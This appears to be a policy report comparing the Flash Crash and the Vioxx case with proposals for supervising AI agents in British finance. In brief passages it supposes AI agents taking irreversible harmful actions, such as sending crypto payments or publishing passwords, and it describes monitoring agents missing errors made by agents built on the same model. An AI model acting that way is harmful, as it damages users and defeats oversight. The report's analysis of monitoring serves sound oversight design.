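The two agencies' staffs released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Markets were already nervous about European government debt on 6 May. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a fall. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and they trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

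The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used a mixture of manual trading and more cautious algorithms, and had taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass 10,000 contracts among themselves in that first minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 instead, although no additional investor wants to keep the contracts.

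Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the first contracts. Their combined holding reached only about 3,300 contracts, or 4% of what the fund company wanted to sell, before they began selling too.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts net while trading nearly 140,000, a third of all volume; the E-mini falls 3% |
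| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but buy only some 200 net |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund company finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual stocks are back near their earlier prices |

By the time of the pause, buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. According to CME's testimony to the Senate (Duffy, 2010), sales of just 1,100 contracts by several traders were then enough to push the E-mini down 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

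CME's software paused trading automatically, and a person could hardly have acted fast enough. The software checks whether the latest price would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. If the chain would move the price too far, the software suspends trading to give buyers time to return.

Individual stocks continued to fall after the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that the market had too few buyers. Some of the remaining orders met only stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, such as one cent, that nobody expects to trade at. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes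 earlier.

The algorithm that started the selling worked as designed, keeping to its target of 9% of trading volume. A test on recorded prices would probably have found no fault, because recorded prices do not react to new orders. A test against simulated traders might have revealed the danger, but the test's designers would have needed to know roughly how real traders would respond.

### Why the explanation took months

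Twelve days after the crash, the two staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). It found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and listed six working hypotheses. It said the work was slow because the staffs were reconstructing millions of trades in thousands of products, and the process for collecting the data was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

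The analysis of futures trading went much faster. On 11 May, five days after the crash, the CFTC's chairman told a House subcommittee about one account that had sold and not bought between about 2:32 and 2:51, supplying about 9% of the volume. All E-mini trading passed through CME, whose records covered every trade in one format, timestamped by one clock and with an identifier for each account. CME could list everyone active in that hour, which by Duffy's count was more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs.

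Stocks traded on many exchanges and private venues at once. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, kept separate audit trails in different formats. An investor who used two brokers could appear as two unrelated customers. Clocks also differed between firms, so investigators had to establish the order of events before they could tell whether a sale on one exchange had caused a fall on another.

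The two agencies had similar expertise and legal powers, so the contrast suggests that disconnected data was the main cause of delay. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC also had to examine thousands of securities, while the CFTC could concentrate on one contract. Identifying a large seller is also easier than explaining a crash, which took even the CFTC months.

### Sorting traders by what they did

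*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) used account-level records to sort more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six categories. Three of the paper's four economists had posts at the CFTC, which gave them access to confidential data.

They sorted the accounts by trading behaviour rather than by what the firms called themselves. Intermediaries bought and sold heavily but kept their holdings nearly constant, and ended the day with a net position of no more than 5% of the contracts they had traded. The busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders. Fundamental buyers and sellers wanted to change how much they held, and their final net position was at least 15% of the contracts they had traded. An account that traded 10,000 contracts and ended the day with 200 more than it started with could therefore be an intermediary, while one that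 ended with 4,000 fewer was a fundamental seller. Small traders traded fewer than ten contracts, and opportunistic traders were those who fitted no other category.

Only 16 accounts qualified as high-frequency traders, but they made up almost 30% of the day's volume. During the crash they rapidly passed contracts back and forth, which made the market look busy but added almost no lasting demand. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. A later version of the paper, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, adds that their trading pattern stayed the same as selling increased and prices fell. Surveillance that looked only for unusual behaviour by individual traders could therefore have missed them.

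A similar method could distinguish AI agents that mainly resell from those that buy for a user, or find a small group of agents responsible for most activity. It would require each agent to have a lasting identifier, like CME's account numbers.

### The dispute over causes

The press soon identified the seller in the joint findings as Waddell & Reed, but not everyone accepted that its order explained the crash. CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the order was being filled. It added that its own systems had worked properly throughout.

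These percentages are a weak defence of the order. Much of the volume used to calculate them came from fast traders passing the same contracts around, and the order was large compared with the number of contracts that anyone was willing to hold. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had functioned well. But the order alone does not explain why so many firms withdrew from trading stocks. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) judged that there was no single culprit and pointed to nervous markets and a shortage of buyers before the large sale.

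In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. The Justice Department and the CFTC accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can trade against them. Large false sell orders make it look as if many people want to sell, which can push the price down and let the spoofer buy cheaply.

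According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's software kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the E-mini market for more than two hours on 6 May. At times these orders made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all visible sell orders. The software changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times, and none of them resulted in a sale. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

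His guilty plea does not establish that he caused the crash. His software had cancelled the orders by about 2:40, some five minutes before the lowest price. The orders may have discouraged buyers and weakened the market, but the steepest part of the fall came after they were cancelled.

The case is more useful as evidence about surveillance. The joint findings did not mention spoofing, although it had taken place on the one exchange with complete records. The transaction data that Kirilenko and colleagues analysed could not have revealed the spoofing, because a cancelled order produces no transaction. CME held the order messages and had questioned Sarao about some of his orders by the time of the crash. Investigators took up the case after another trader studied the data independently and sent the CFTC a tip.

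Complete records were therefore not enough. Someone had to know which pattern to look for, and because honest traders also cancel most of their orders, prosecutors needed evidence of intent. Some of that evidence came from Sarao's emails to the programmers who built his software, which prosecutors needed legal powers to obtain. The law was also less clear at the time of the crash, because Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing in futures markets until July 2010, two months later.

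### MIDAS and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's first new surveillance system, the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), began operating in January 2013. It collects the data feeds that exchanges already sell to traders, about a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond. Staff can use it to rebuild the public order book for any stock, including cancelled orders. The SEC filled a gap in its own skills by buying the system from Tradeworx, which practised high-frequency trading and was part of the industry the SEC supervised.

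MIDAS was ready fairly quickly because the feeds it uses already existed and anyone could buy them. The feeds do not identify the traders, just as AISI's count of public agent tools seldom showed who was using the tools.

To identify traders, the SEC needed a system that followed each order from the customer through every broker and exchange. On 11 July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build this Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and on 15 November 2016 it approved their plan (Federal Register, 2026). The exchanges then hired a contractor related to Tradeworx, missed their first deadline in 2017 and replaced the contractor in 2019 with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers' reporting was delayed again in 2020. WatersTechnology's *SEC Issues Another CAT Reprieve as Monday's Milestone Passes Quietly* described a live system with few, if any, brokers reporting to it.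 Large brokers began reporting that June, ten years after the crash.

The SEC had expertise and a binding rule throughout those years, but it still depended on competing exchanges to agree on a design, share the costs and manage a contractor. Companies can therefore take a long time to pool their records even when a law requires it.

The audit trail also cost much more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the trail's annual operating cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million in 2016 to more than $248 million in the 2025 budget, before cuts reduced it to about $156 million in the 2026 budget. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's approval of the arrangement for dividing these costs between exchanges and brokers.

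In March 2026 the SEC approved cost cuts that included deleting older records from the audit trail, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). This limits how far back investigators can look. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. If similar conduct in stocks took as long to discover, the audit trail's copy of the orders would be gone unless somebody had already saved it for an investigation.

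The system raised privacy objections because it was designed to link orders to customers' names and other personal details. This would have made it valuable to hackers and given the government a view of millions of people's investments. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as quoted by Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. Earlier in 2026, the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the system. Investigators can still use a code to connect one customer's orders, but they must ask the broker who the customer is. This slows them somewhat in a few cases and removes much of the risk to everyone else.

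By April 2026 the SEC was asking whether it should replace the audit trail with a different one, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, an analysis by the law firm Katten. On 20 November it proposed to keep the system and take control of it from the 29 exchanges and associations that jointly run it. They and the brokers would report substantially the same data to the SEC or its appointee, and Congress would fund the system. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing arrangement remains in force for now.

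Congressional funding could end the dispute over fees, but if Congress later cut the budget, the SEC might be unable to keep the system going despite having the legal power to run it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes over, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

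Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two clocks at opposite ends of that range would differ by a tenth of a second. In the 14 seconds before the 2010 pause, about 390 E-mini contracts traded every tenth of a second, so even this standard would leave the order of some events at different firms uncertain.

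If the audit trail had existed in 2010, it would have made the stock-market half of the investigation much faster. It covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not have included the fund company's sale or Sarao's orders, and the SEC and CFTC would still have had to combine their records. It also could not have stopped the crash, since firms generally have until the following morning to report.

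### Pausing the market

Regulators improved the rules for halting trading much sooner than they improved trading records. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule for single-stock circuit breakers. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes.

The rule had to cover every exchange because on 6 May the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on as normal. The preliminary report left open whether this had calmed the market or sent sellers to places with even fewer buyers. A circuit breaker for the whole stock market already existed, but the fall was not deep enough to trigger it.

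In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the trial rule with a system called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The exchanges also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Falls of that size halted trading four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

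Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges halted 471 stocks and funds a total of 1,278 times. Some of the funds held stocks that were also halted, which made the funds hard to price and traders less willing to buy them. The pauses were designed for single stocks and had unexpected effects when hundreds happened together. The exchanges later changed the rules.

The exchanges introduced the circuit breakers quickly because they already controlled access to trading. Their members are licensed firms that have agreed to the exchange's rules and can lose membership for breaking them. Orders arrive as standard messages, so software can measure a price move and apply the same limit to everyone. Exchanges can also refuse new orders, and in 2010 they could cancel the worst trades afterwards.

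A marketplace that admits agents under shared rules could copy much of this. But on the open internet, an agent needs no licence to visit a website or write to another agent, and its messages may be ordinary prose. A model's developer could suspend service to all its customers, but this would also stop agents doing unrelated work and leave agents on other developers' models running. Reversing the damage may also be impossible if an agent has already sent a cryptocurrency payment or published someone's password.

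## Vioxx and the monitoring of approved drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates medicines before they go on sale and monitors them afterwards, so its history can help show whether an agency that is good at the first job becomes good at the second. Drug companies run the clinical trials, and FDA reviewers use the results to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks. By 2000 the agency had long experience of this work, but it was much weaker at monitoring drugs already in use, as the public learned from the case of the painkiller Vioxx.

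### From approval to withdrawal

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers and less bleeding than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. In 2004, Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that had approved Vioxx, the Office of New Drugs, told the Senate Finance Committee that about 5,000 patients had taken it in the early trials without an increase in heart attacks or strokes (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004). David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, disagreed at the same hearing. He said that one of Merck's trials before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

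After approval, Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial, VIGOR, used a high dose of Vioxx. It had no placebo group, because patients on a placebo would have been left in pain. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, a fivefold difference. Because there were so few heart attacks, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 1.7 to 20.

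The published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks and presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) revealed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper in November 2000. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule out that naproxen protected the heart. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

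The FDA had the VIGOR results by June 2000 and changed the drug's label in April 2002. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham objected that the information was not in the "Warnings" section and said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Merck withdrew Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) on 30 September 2004 because of a trial testing whether it could also prevent growths in the colon. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Kweder credited the FDA's vigilance, since the agency had required Merck to monitor heart risks in such trials. That is partly fair, but the trial existed because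 Merck wanted to sell Vioxx for another purpose.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham had meanwhile studied the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, 26,748 of them had taken Vioxx. His team published the results in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), which compared Vioxx with celecoxib, a similar drug, and also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

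| Evidence | Comparison | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, 2000 | High dose with naproxen, heart attacks | 5.0 (1.7 to 20.1) |
| Kaiser records, all doses | With celecoxib, heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Kaiser records, high dose | With celecoxib, same outcomes | 3.6 (1.3 to 10.1) |
| Colon trial, 2004 | Standard dose with placebo, clot-related events | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.1) |

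These studies largely agree that Vioxx raised the risk, but estimates of how many people it harmed vary widely. Graham calculated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States from the Kaiser results, and 88,000 to 139,000 from Merck's trials. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* suggests as many as 1.3 million extra events worldwide, based on multiplying 16 extra events per 1,000 trial patients by 80 million users. This figure is probably far too high, because many of those users took Vioxx for much less time than the trial patients did.

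Researchers also dispute when Merck could have known of the heart risk. Its chief executive told the Senate that, until the colon trial, the combined randomised trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events, according to HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events Data*. Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that they found the rate of clot-related events or death by December 2000 was already 2.18 times as high on Vioxx as on placebo. The two claims cover slightly different outcomes, because Ross's team also counted deaths from any cause. Still, the pooled data were a good reason to investigate almost four years before the withdrawal.

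### What trials before approval miss

If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 patients. A single case might not help, since reviewers would have to decide whether the drug had caused it. And if none of the 3,000 patients was seriously harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 10,000 people among ten million users.

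Vioxx posed a different problem because heart attacks are common. Suppose that five in 1,000 people in some group have a heart attack each year and that a drug raises the risk by half. If 1,500 people take the drug for six months and another 1,500 take a placebo, the company can expect about six heart attacks in the first group and four in the second. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Yet if a million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 2,500 extra heart attacks.

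A short trial will also miss harm that appears only after long use. Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the risk from Vioxx rose only after 18 months. The journal withdrew that statement in 2006 because the correct statistical test did not support it, so Vioxx is weaker evidence of delayed harm than many early accounts suggest.

Companies often exclude patients from trials if they have other illnesses or take other medicines, which hides interactions between drugs. Suppose 2% of future users also take a second drug, and the combination harms one in 100 of them. A trial of 3,000 typical users would include 60 people taking both drugs and would have a 45% chance of revealing a case, but it would have no chance if the company excluded those 60.

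### The reviewers and the epidemiologists

After approving a drug, the FDA relied heavily on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. It could not calculate from these reports how often a side effect occurred, because it did not know how many cases went unreported. According to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, the FDA's safety staff reviewed such reports on Vioxx in 2001. They concluded that they could not establish whether Vioxx caused heart problems, because many of its users were elderly and already at high risk.

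The Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve a drug and what to do if problems appeared later. The Office of Drug Safety mainly advised it.

| In the 2005 fiscal year | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Power to act on an approved drug | Yes | No |

The imbalance in staff was somewhat smaller than it looks, because the Office of New Drugs also worked on safety. The FDA estimated that this work, before or after approval, took 51% of the office's time. But the safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years, four of them only acting. Its staff told GAO that some of the analyses they sent to the Office of New Drugs disappeared into a "black hole". Their managers could not list the safety actions that staff had recommended in 2004, because nobody tracked the recommendations.

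The painkiller Bextra shows how this arrangement could delay a decision. In March 2004, safety staff recommended the FDA's strongest label warning because they had found serious skin reactions 8 to 13 times as often as with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs asked for another analysis and agreed about five months later. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of these reactions.

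In another dispute, safety staff wanted to withdraw the arthritis drug Arava because of liver damage. The Office of New Drugs did not let them present their analysis to outside advisers, arguing that some of the cases were not acute liver failure or had not been caused by the drug. GAO criticised the FDA for having no clear rules on who should present evidence or when a risk required action, but it did not judge who was right about the science.

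The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the whole system. The institute released its review in September 2006 and published it as a book, *The Future of Drug Safety*, in 2007. The chapter on the agency's culture, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), traces much of the conflict to differences in training. Most reviewers were doctors used to randomised trials, and they often regarded studies of patient records as "soft". The epidemiologists gave such studies more weight but knew less about the trials that had shown a drug's benefits.

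The FDA's funding reinforced the division. Since 1992 drug companies had paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency had promised to meet deadlines for approval decisions. It had no comparable deadlines for investigating dangers from approved drugs. Until 2002 it could not spend the fees on monitoring those drugs, and after that it could spend only about 5% of the fees on monitoring, with restrictions.

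The FDA had epidemiologists and a permanent monitoring office, but it lacked good data and some important legal powers. It could withdraw a drug's approval, but generally had to negotiate new warnings with the manufacturer and could order a safety study only in limited cases. GAO cites an estimate that companies completed only 24% of the studies they had agreed to between 1991 and 2003. The epidemiologists also lacked authority within the agency, and hiring more of them would not have changed that.

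### One agency or two

Graham told the Senate that the FDA had an inherent conflict of interest, because the people who approved a drug later judged whether it was dangerous. If they acted against it, they might seem to admit a mistake. He said that when he concluded in August 2004 that nobody should use high-dose Vioxx, managers pressed him to change the conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting his study. Kweder said that colleagues raised scientific questions and Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily.

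Critics proposed a separate centre or agency for drugs already on the market. Such an agency could publish a warning without first persuading the office that had approved the drug. Even Kweder called an independent safety office "an idea worth looking carefully at", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004).

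The Institute of Medicine committee preferred to keep drug review and safety monitoring in the same agency. A drug with a serious side effect may still be the best treatment for some patients, so the committee wanted one organisation to weigh harm against benefit. It also expected that a separate agency would lack the knowledge reviewers gain from years of studying a drug's trials. It recommended adding a safety specialist to every review team and giving the review and monitoring offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It conceded that Congress might have to break up the existing structure if these reforms failed to restore public trust.

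An independent agency might have acted sooner on Bextra, because the safety staff already had an analysis and a recommendation. It would probably have helped less with Vioxx in 2001, when the safety staff considered their data inadequate. Joint authority removes some of the conflict of interest and keeps reviewers' knowledge available, but two offices that disagree can block each other.

### The 2007 law and Sentinel

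In September 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later reported to Congress that the act gave the FDA new powers over drug safety and authorised more money for this work, from both taxes and companies' fees. The FDA could now order a company to study a suspected danger after a drug was approved, require changes to a label and fine companies that refused. The law also required the FDA to screen its side-effect reports every two weeks, one of the goals that the Institute of Medicine had suggested, but it did not create a separate safety agency.

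The law also required the FDA to build a system for actively searching health records, covering 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health-care organisations convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. To compare heart attacks among users of two painkillers, for example, the FDA and its coordinating centre write a program that defines "new user" and "heart attack". Each data holder runs the program on its own records and usually returns only totals or other summary results, which the centre combines.

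A pilot began in 2009 and met the target of 100 million people, and the FDA launched the full Sentinel system in 2016. The pilot was set up much faster than the stock market's audit trail. Sentinel did not need a central store of everyone's records, and insurers already recorded diagnoses and prescriptions in standard codes to pay bills.

The pilot found a rare harm that an unusually large trial had missed. Before the FDA approved RotaTeq, a vaccine against a stomach virus, about 34,000 infants received it in a trial that found no increase in a dangerous bowel obstruction. In 2014, Yih and colleagues reported that the vaccine caused roughly 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, based on about half a million first doses in the pilot's records. At that rate, only about half an extra case would be expected among the vaccinated infants in the trial.

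Its work on the blood thinner dabigatran was less reliable. The FDA had received many reports of bleeding, but in 2012 the pilot found no more bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, an older drug. That analysis adjusted little for differences between patients. In 2014, a more careful FDA study of over 134,000 older patients found more stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

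Judith Maro and colleagues, some of them at the FDA, reviewed Sentinel's use from 2016 to 2021. The agency used it to investigate 133 safety concerns and finished with 54 of them. It also decided 197 times that Sentinel could not adequately answer a question, most often one about harm to unborn children, cancer or death. Insurance records may omit a patient's smoking or the aspirin they buy without a prescription, and a patient's records may end when they change insurers. Sentinel worked best for blood clots, which suggests that it would suit a danger like that of Vioxx. When Sentinel is inadequate, the FDA can use its legal power to order a study from the manufacturer.

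### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein, who later counted agents' tools for AISI, wrote the paper. Its proposals included approval stages before release and mandatory industry fees to fund regulators. The FDA's experience suggests that such fees should also fund monitoring, because a regulator that can spend them only on approvals will probably neglect it.

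The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the models they are built on. A regulator can ask whether a medical chatbot is safe and effective for a stated purpose, much as it would with a drug, but a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can list all the harms to test for.

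AI models are easier to test than drugs in one respect. AISI can rerun a model thousands of times under the same conditions, while each extra patient in a drug trial costs money and may come to harm. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs is therefore easier to find before release than an equally rare side effect, if the test reproduces the conditions that cause the failure.

Those conditions are harder to reproduce for agents, because agents respond to one another. Shopping agents, for example, can change the prices that other agents face, so an agent's past failure rate may no longer apply even if nobody has altered the model. By contrast, the effect of a Vioxx tablet did not depend on how many other people took the drug or whether a competitor had launched another painkiller. Antibiotics are a partial exception among drugs, since heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other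 people.

A supervisor could still copy Sentinel's method to collect totals of agents and failures if deployers first agreed on what counts as a failure. But those totals would not show how a harmful instruction passed from one company to the next. The AI Now Institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses systemic risk, may offer more useful lessons for foundation models than the FDA does.

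## British financial regulators and AI agents

Britain's financial regulators already have economists, permanent monitoring staff and legal powers to demand records, but they know less about how AI models behave. Their skills gap is roughly the reverse of AISI's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial companies treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank of England protects the stability of the financial system, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the finances of banks and insurers.

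Financial companies in Britain have begun to use AI agents, mostly within tight limits. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth joint survey on AI by the Bank and the FCA. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of companies that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of companies, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. These figures count companies, not transactions, so they do not show how much business the 2% account for.

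### The Agentic Supervisory Model

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI might change retail financial services by 2030, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. He drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) appeared on 6 July and contains seven recommendations. The sixth is that the FCA build what Mills calls an Agentic Supervisory Model.

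Companies usually interpret the rules themselves, assemble evidence and send it to the FCA at intervals. Supervisors compare it with what they expect and ask further questions. Mills wants AI agents to do more of this work, so that supervision becomes more continuous. He uses a scale of autonomy to describe how far the FCA should go.

| Level | What the AI does | Example at the FCA |
|---|---|---|
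| Operator | Serves as a tool that a person directs | Searches and summarises documents |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside a person | Drafts text and checks information |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Links evidence from several companies and suggests further enquiries |
| Approver | Prepares actions for a person to authorise | Drafts a request for information and waits for a supervisor's approval |
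| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits while a person watches | None, because Mills advises the FCA to stop at Approver |

The FCA would begin with tools for its own staff and then prepare for its agents to deal directly with companies' agents. If complaints about a bank's loan decisions rose, an FCA agent could draft a request for the bank's records, and a supervisor would approve it. The bank's agent would find and send the records. The FCA's agent would compare them with the rules and list any problems for the supervisor, who would decide what to do.

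This could save both sides time, but if the two agents ran on the same model, the FCA's agent might overlook a mistake for the same reason the bank's agent made it. This is a realistic concern because language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. The FCA could reduce the risk by using several models and having staff check a sample of the results.

Mills also wants the FCA to compare outcomes across companies in near real time. This part of his plan is the closest to monitoring an agent ecosystem. He suggests tools that would search trades and orders for market abuse, detect when companies depend on the same model or data provider, and combine complaints, prices and customer outcomes from many companies.

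Combined figures can reveal a problem that no single company would notice. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model, each makes 1,000 loan decisions a week, and 2% of decisions normally lead to a complaint. Each lender expects about 20 complaints a week, with a standard deviation of about 4. If an update to the model raises the complaint rate to 2.4%, each lender receives about four more, which looks like ordinary variation. But total complaints rise from about 1,000 to 1,200, which is more than six standard deviations for the combined total.

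The FCA would also have to know which lenders use the model. If it pooled the complaints of 500 similar lenders, only 50 of which used the model, the 200 extra complaints would be two standard deviations and could be due to chance. The example also assumes that complaints at different lenders are independent. A rise in interest rates might increase complaints everywhere and make a faulty model's effect harder to detect.

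People would still decide whether to intervene, which limits how quickly the FCA could act. The Bank and the FCA run a forum of industry and academic experts called the AI Consortium. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one of its working groups observed that contagion could spread within minutes after a provider's systems fail, while correlated errors might spread gradually and become visible only when someone compares companies. Mills's model seems better suited to these slower errors. In the Flash Crash, an exchange's software had to pause trading before people could react, and fast-moving agents may need similar automatic limits.

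### Data and staff for continuous supervision

Mills expects companies to move from periodic returns towards continuous, structured data, and to send some reports automatically when particular events occur. The companies' agents and the FCA's would need verifiable identities, permissions and records of each exchange, as well as rules for referring a problem to a person. Both sides would also have to agree on what the data mean.

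Mills recommends a detailed study of these data requirements. He leaves open whether the FCA should require machine-readable records widely or arrange exchanges between agents case by case. Small companies would probably need more time to adapt than large ones, and might need simpler systems. The FCA can compel the companies it supervises to provide much of this information, but legal power alone may not produce compatible records quickly, as the American stock market's audit trail showed.

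Continuous data would also produce many false alarms. If the FCA tracked 1,000 independent measures each day and investigated every movement of more than two standard deviations, it would get about 45 alerts a day from chance alone. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would reduce this to about three alerts a day, but the FCA would miss more real problems. Mills advises the FCA to reconsider its thresholds so that better monitoring does not discourage companies from taking reasonable risks.

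The staff would need to understand AI systems and trace how failures spread between companies. Mills calls for significant retraining, new roles and clear rules on who is accountable for agents' work. However, the recommendation includes no staff numbers, budget or deadline. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, suggests the most pressing issue may be whether the FCA's supervisory capacity can keep pace.

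### Learning to assess models

Mills's fourth recommendation is that the FCA build its own capacity to assess AI models and systems, so that it does not rely solely on what companies and developers report about their products. This would give the FCA some of the expertise that AISI already has. The team doing this work would belong to the FCA's AI Lab, which already lets companies test their use of AI with the regulator.

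Expertise in model testing would help the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explain what its monitoring detects. Suppose complaints about debt advice rise after a developer updates a model. The FCA could tell from the complaints that something had changed, but not why. An assessment team could give the old and new versions the same 500 customer cases, repeat each case several times and examine where the advice differed. FCA staff would know which answers could harm someone in debt, but they would need help from model testers to design the cases, control the conditions and decide how many runs were enough.

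AISI's staff could run the comparison, but they would need a financial supervisor to decide which differences mattered. Singapore AISI found a similar need when it moved from testing models to testing whole systems.

Mills wants the new team to work with developers, researchers and financial companies, and to study models before they become part of companies' core operations. The team would publish what it learns, and the FCA would expand or change the work depending on whether it improved supervision. Mills advises against certifying models, duplicating existing tests or building large-scale infrastructure. These limits make the proposal cheaper and more achievable, but the team would have to choose its cases carefully.

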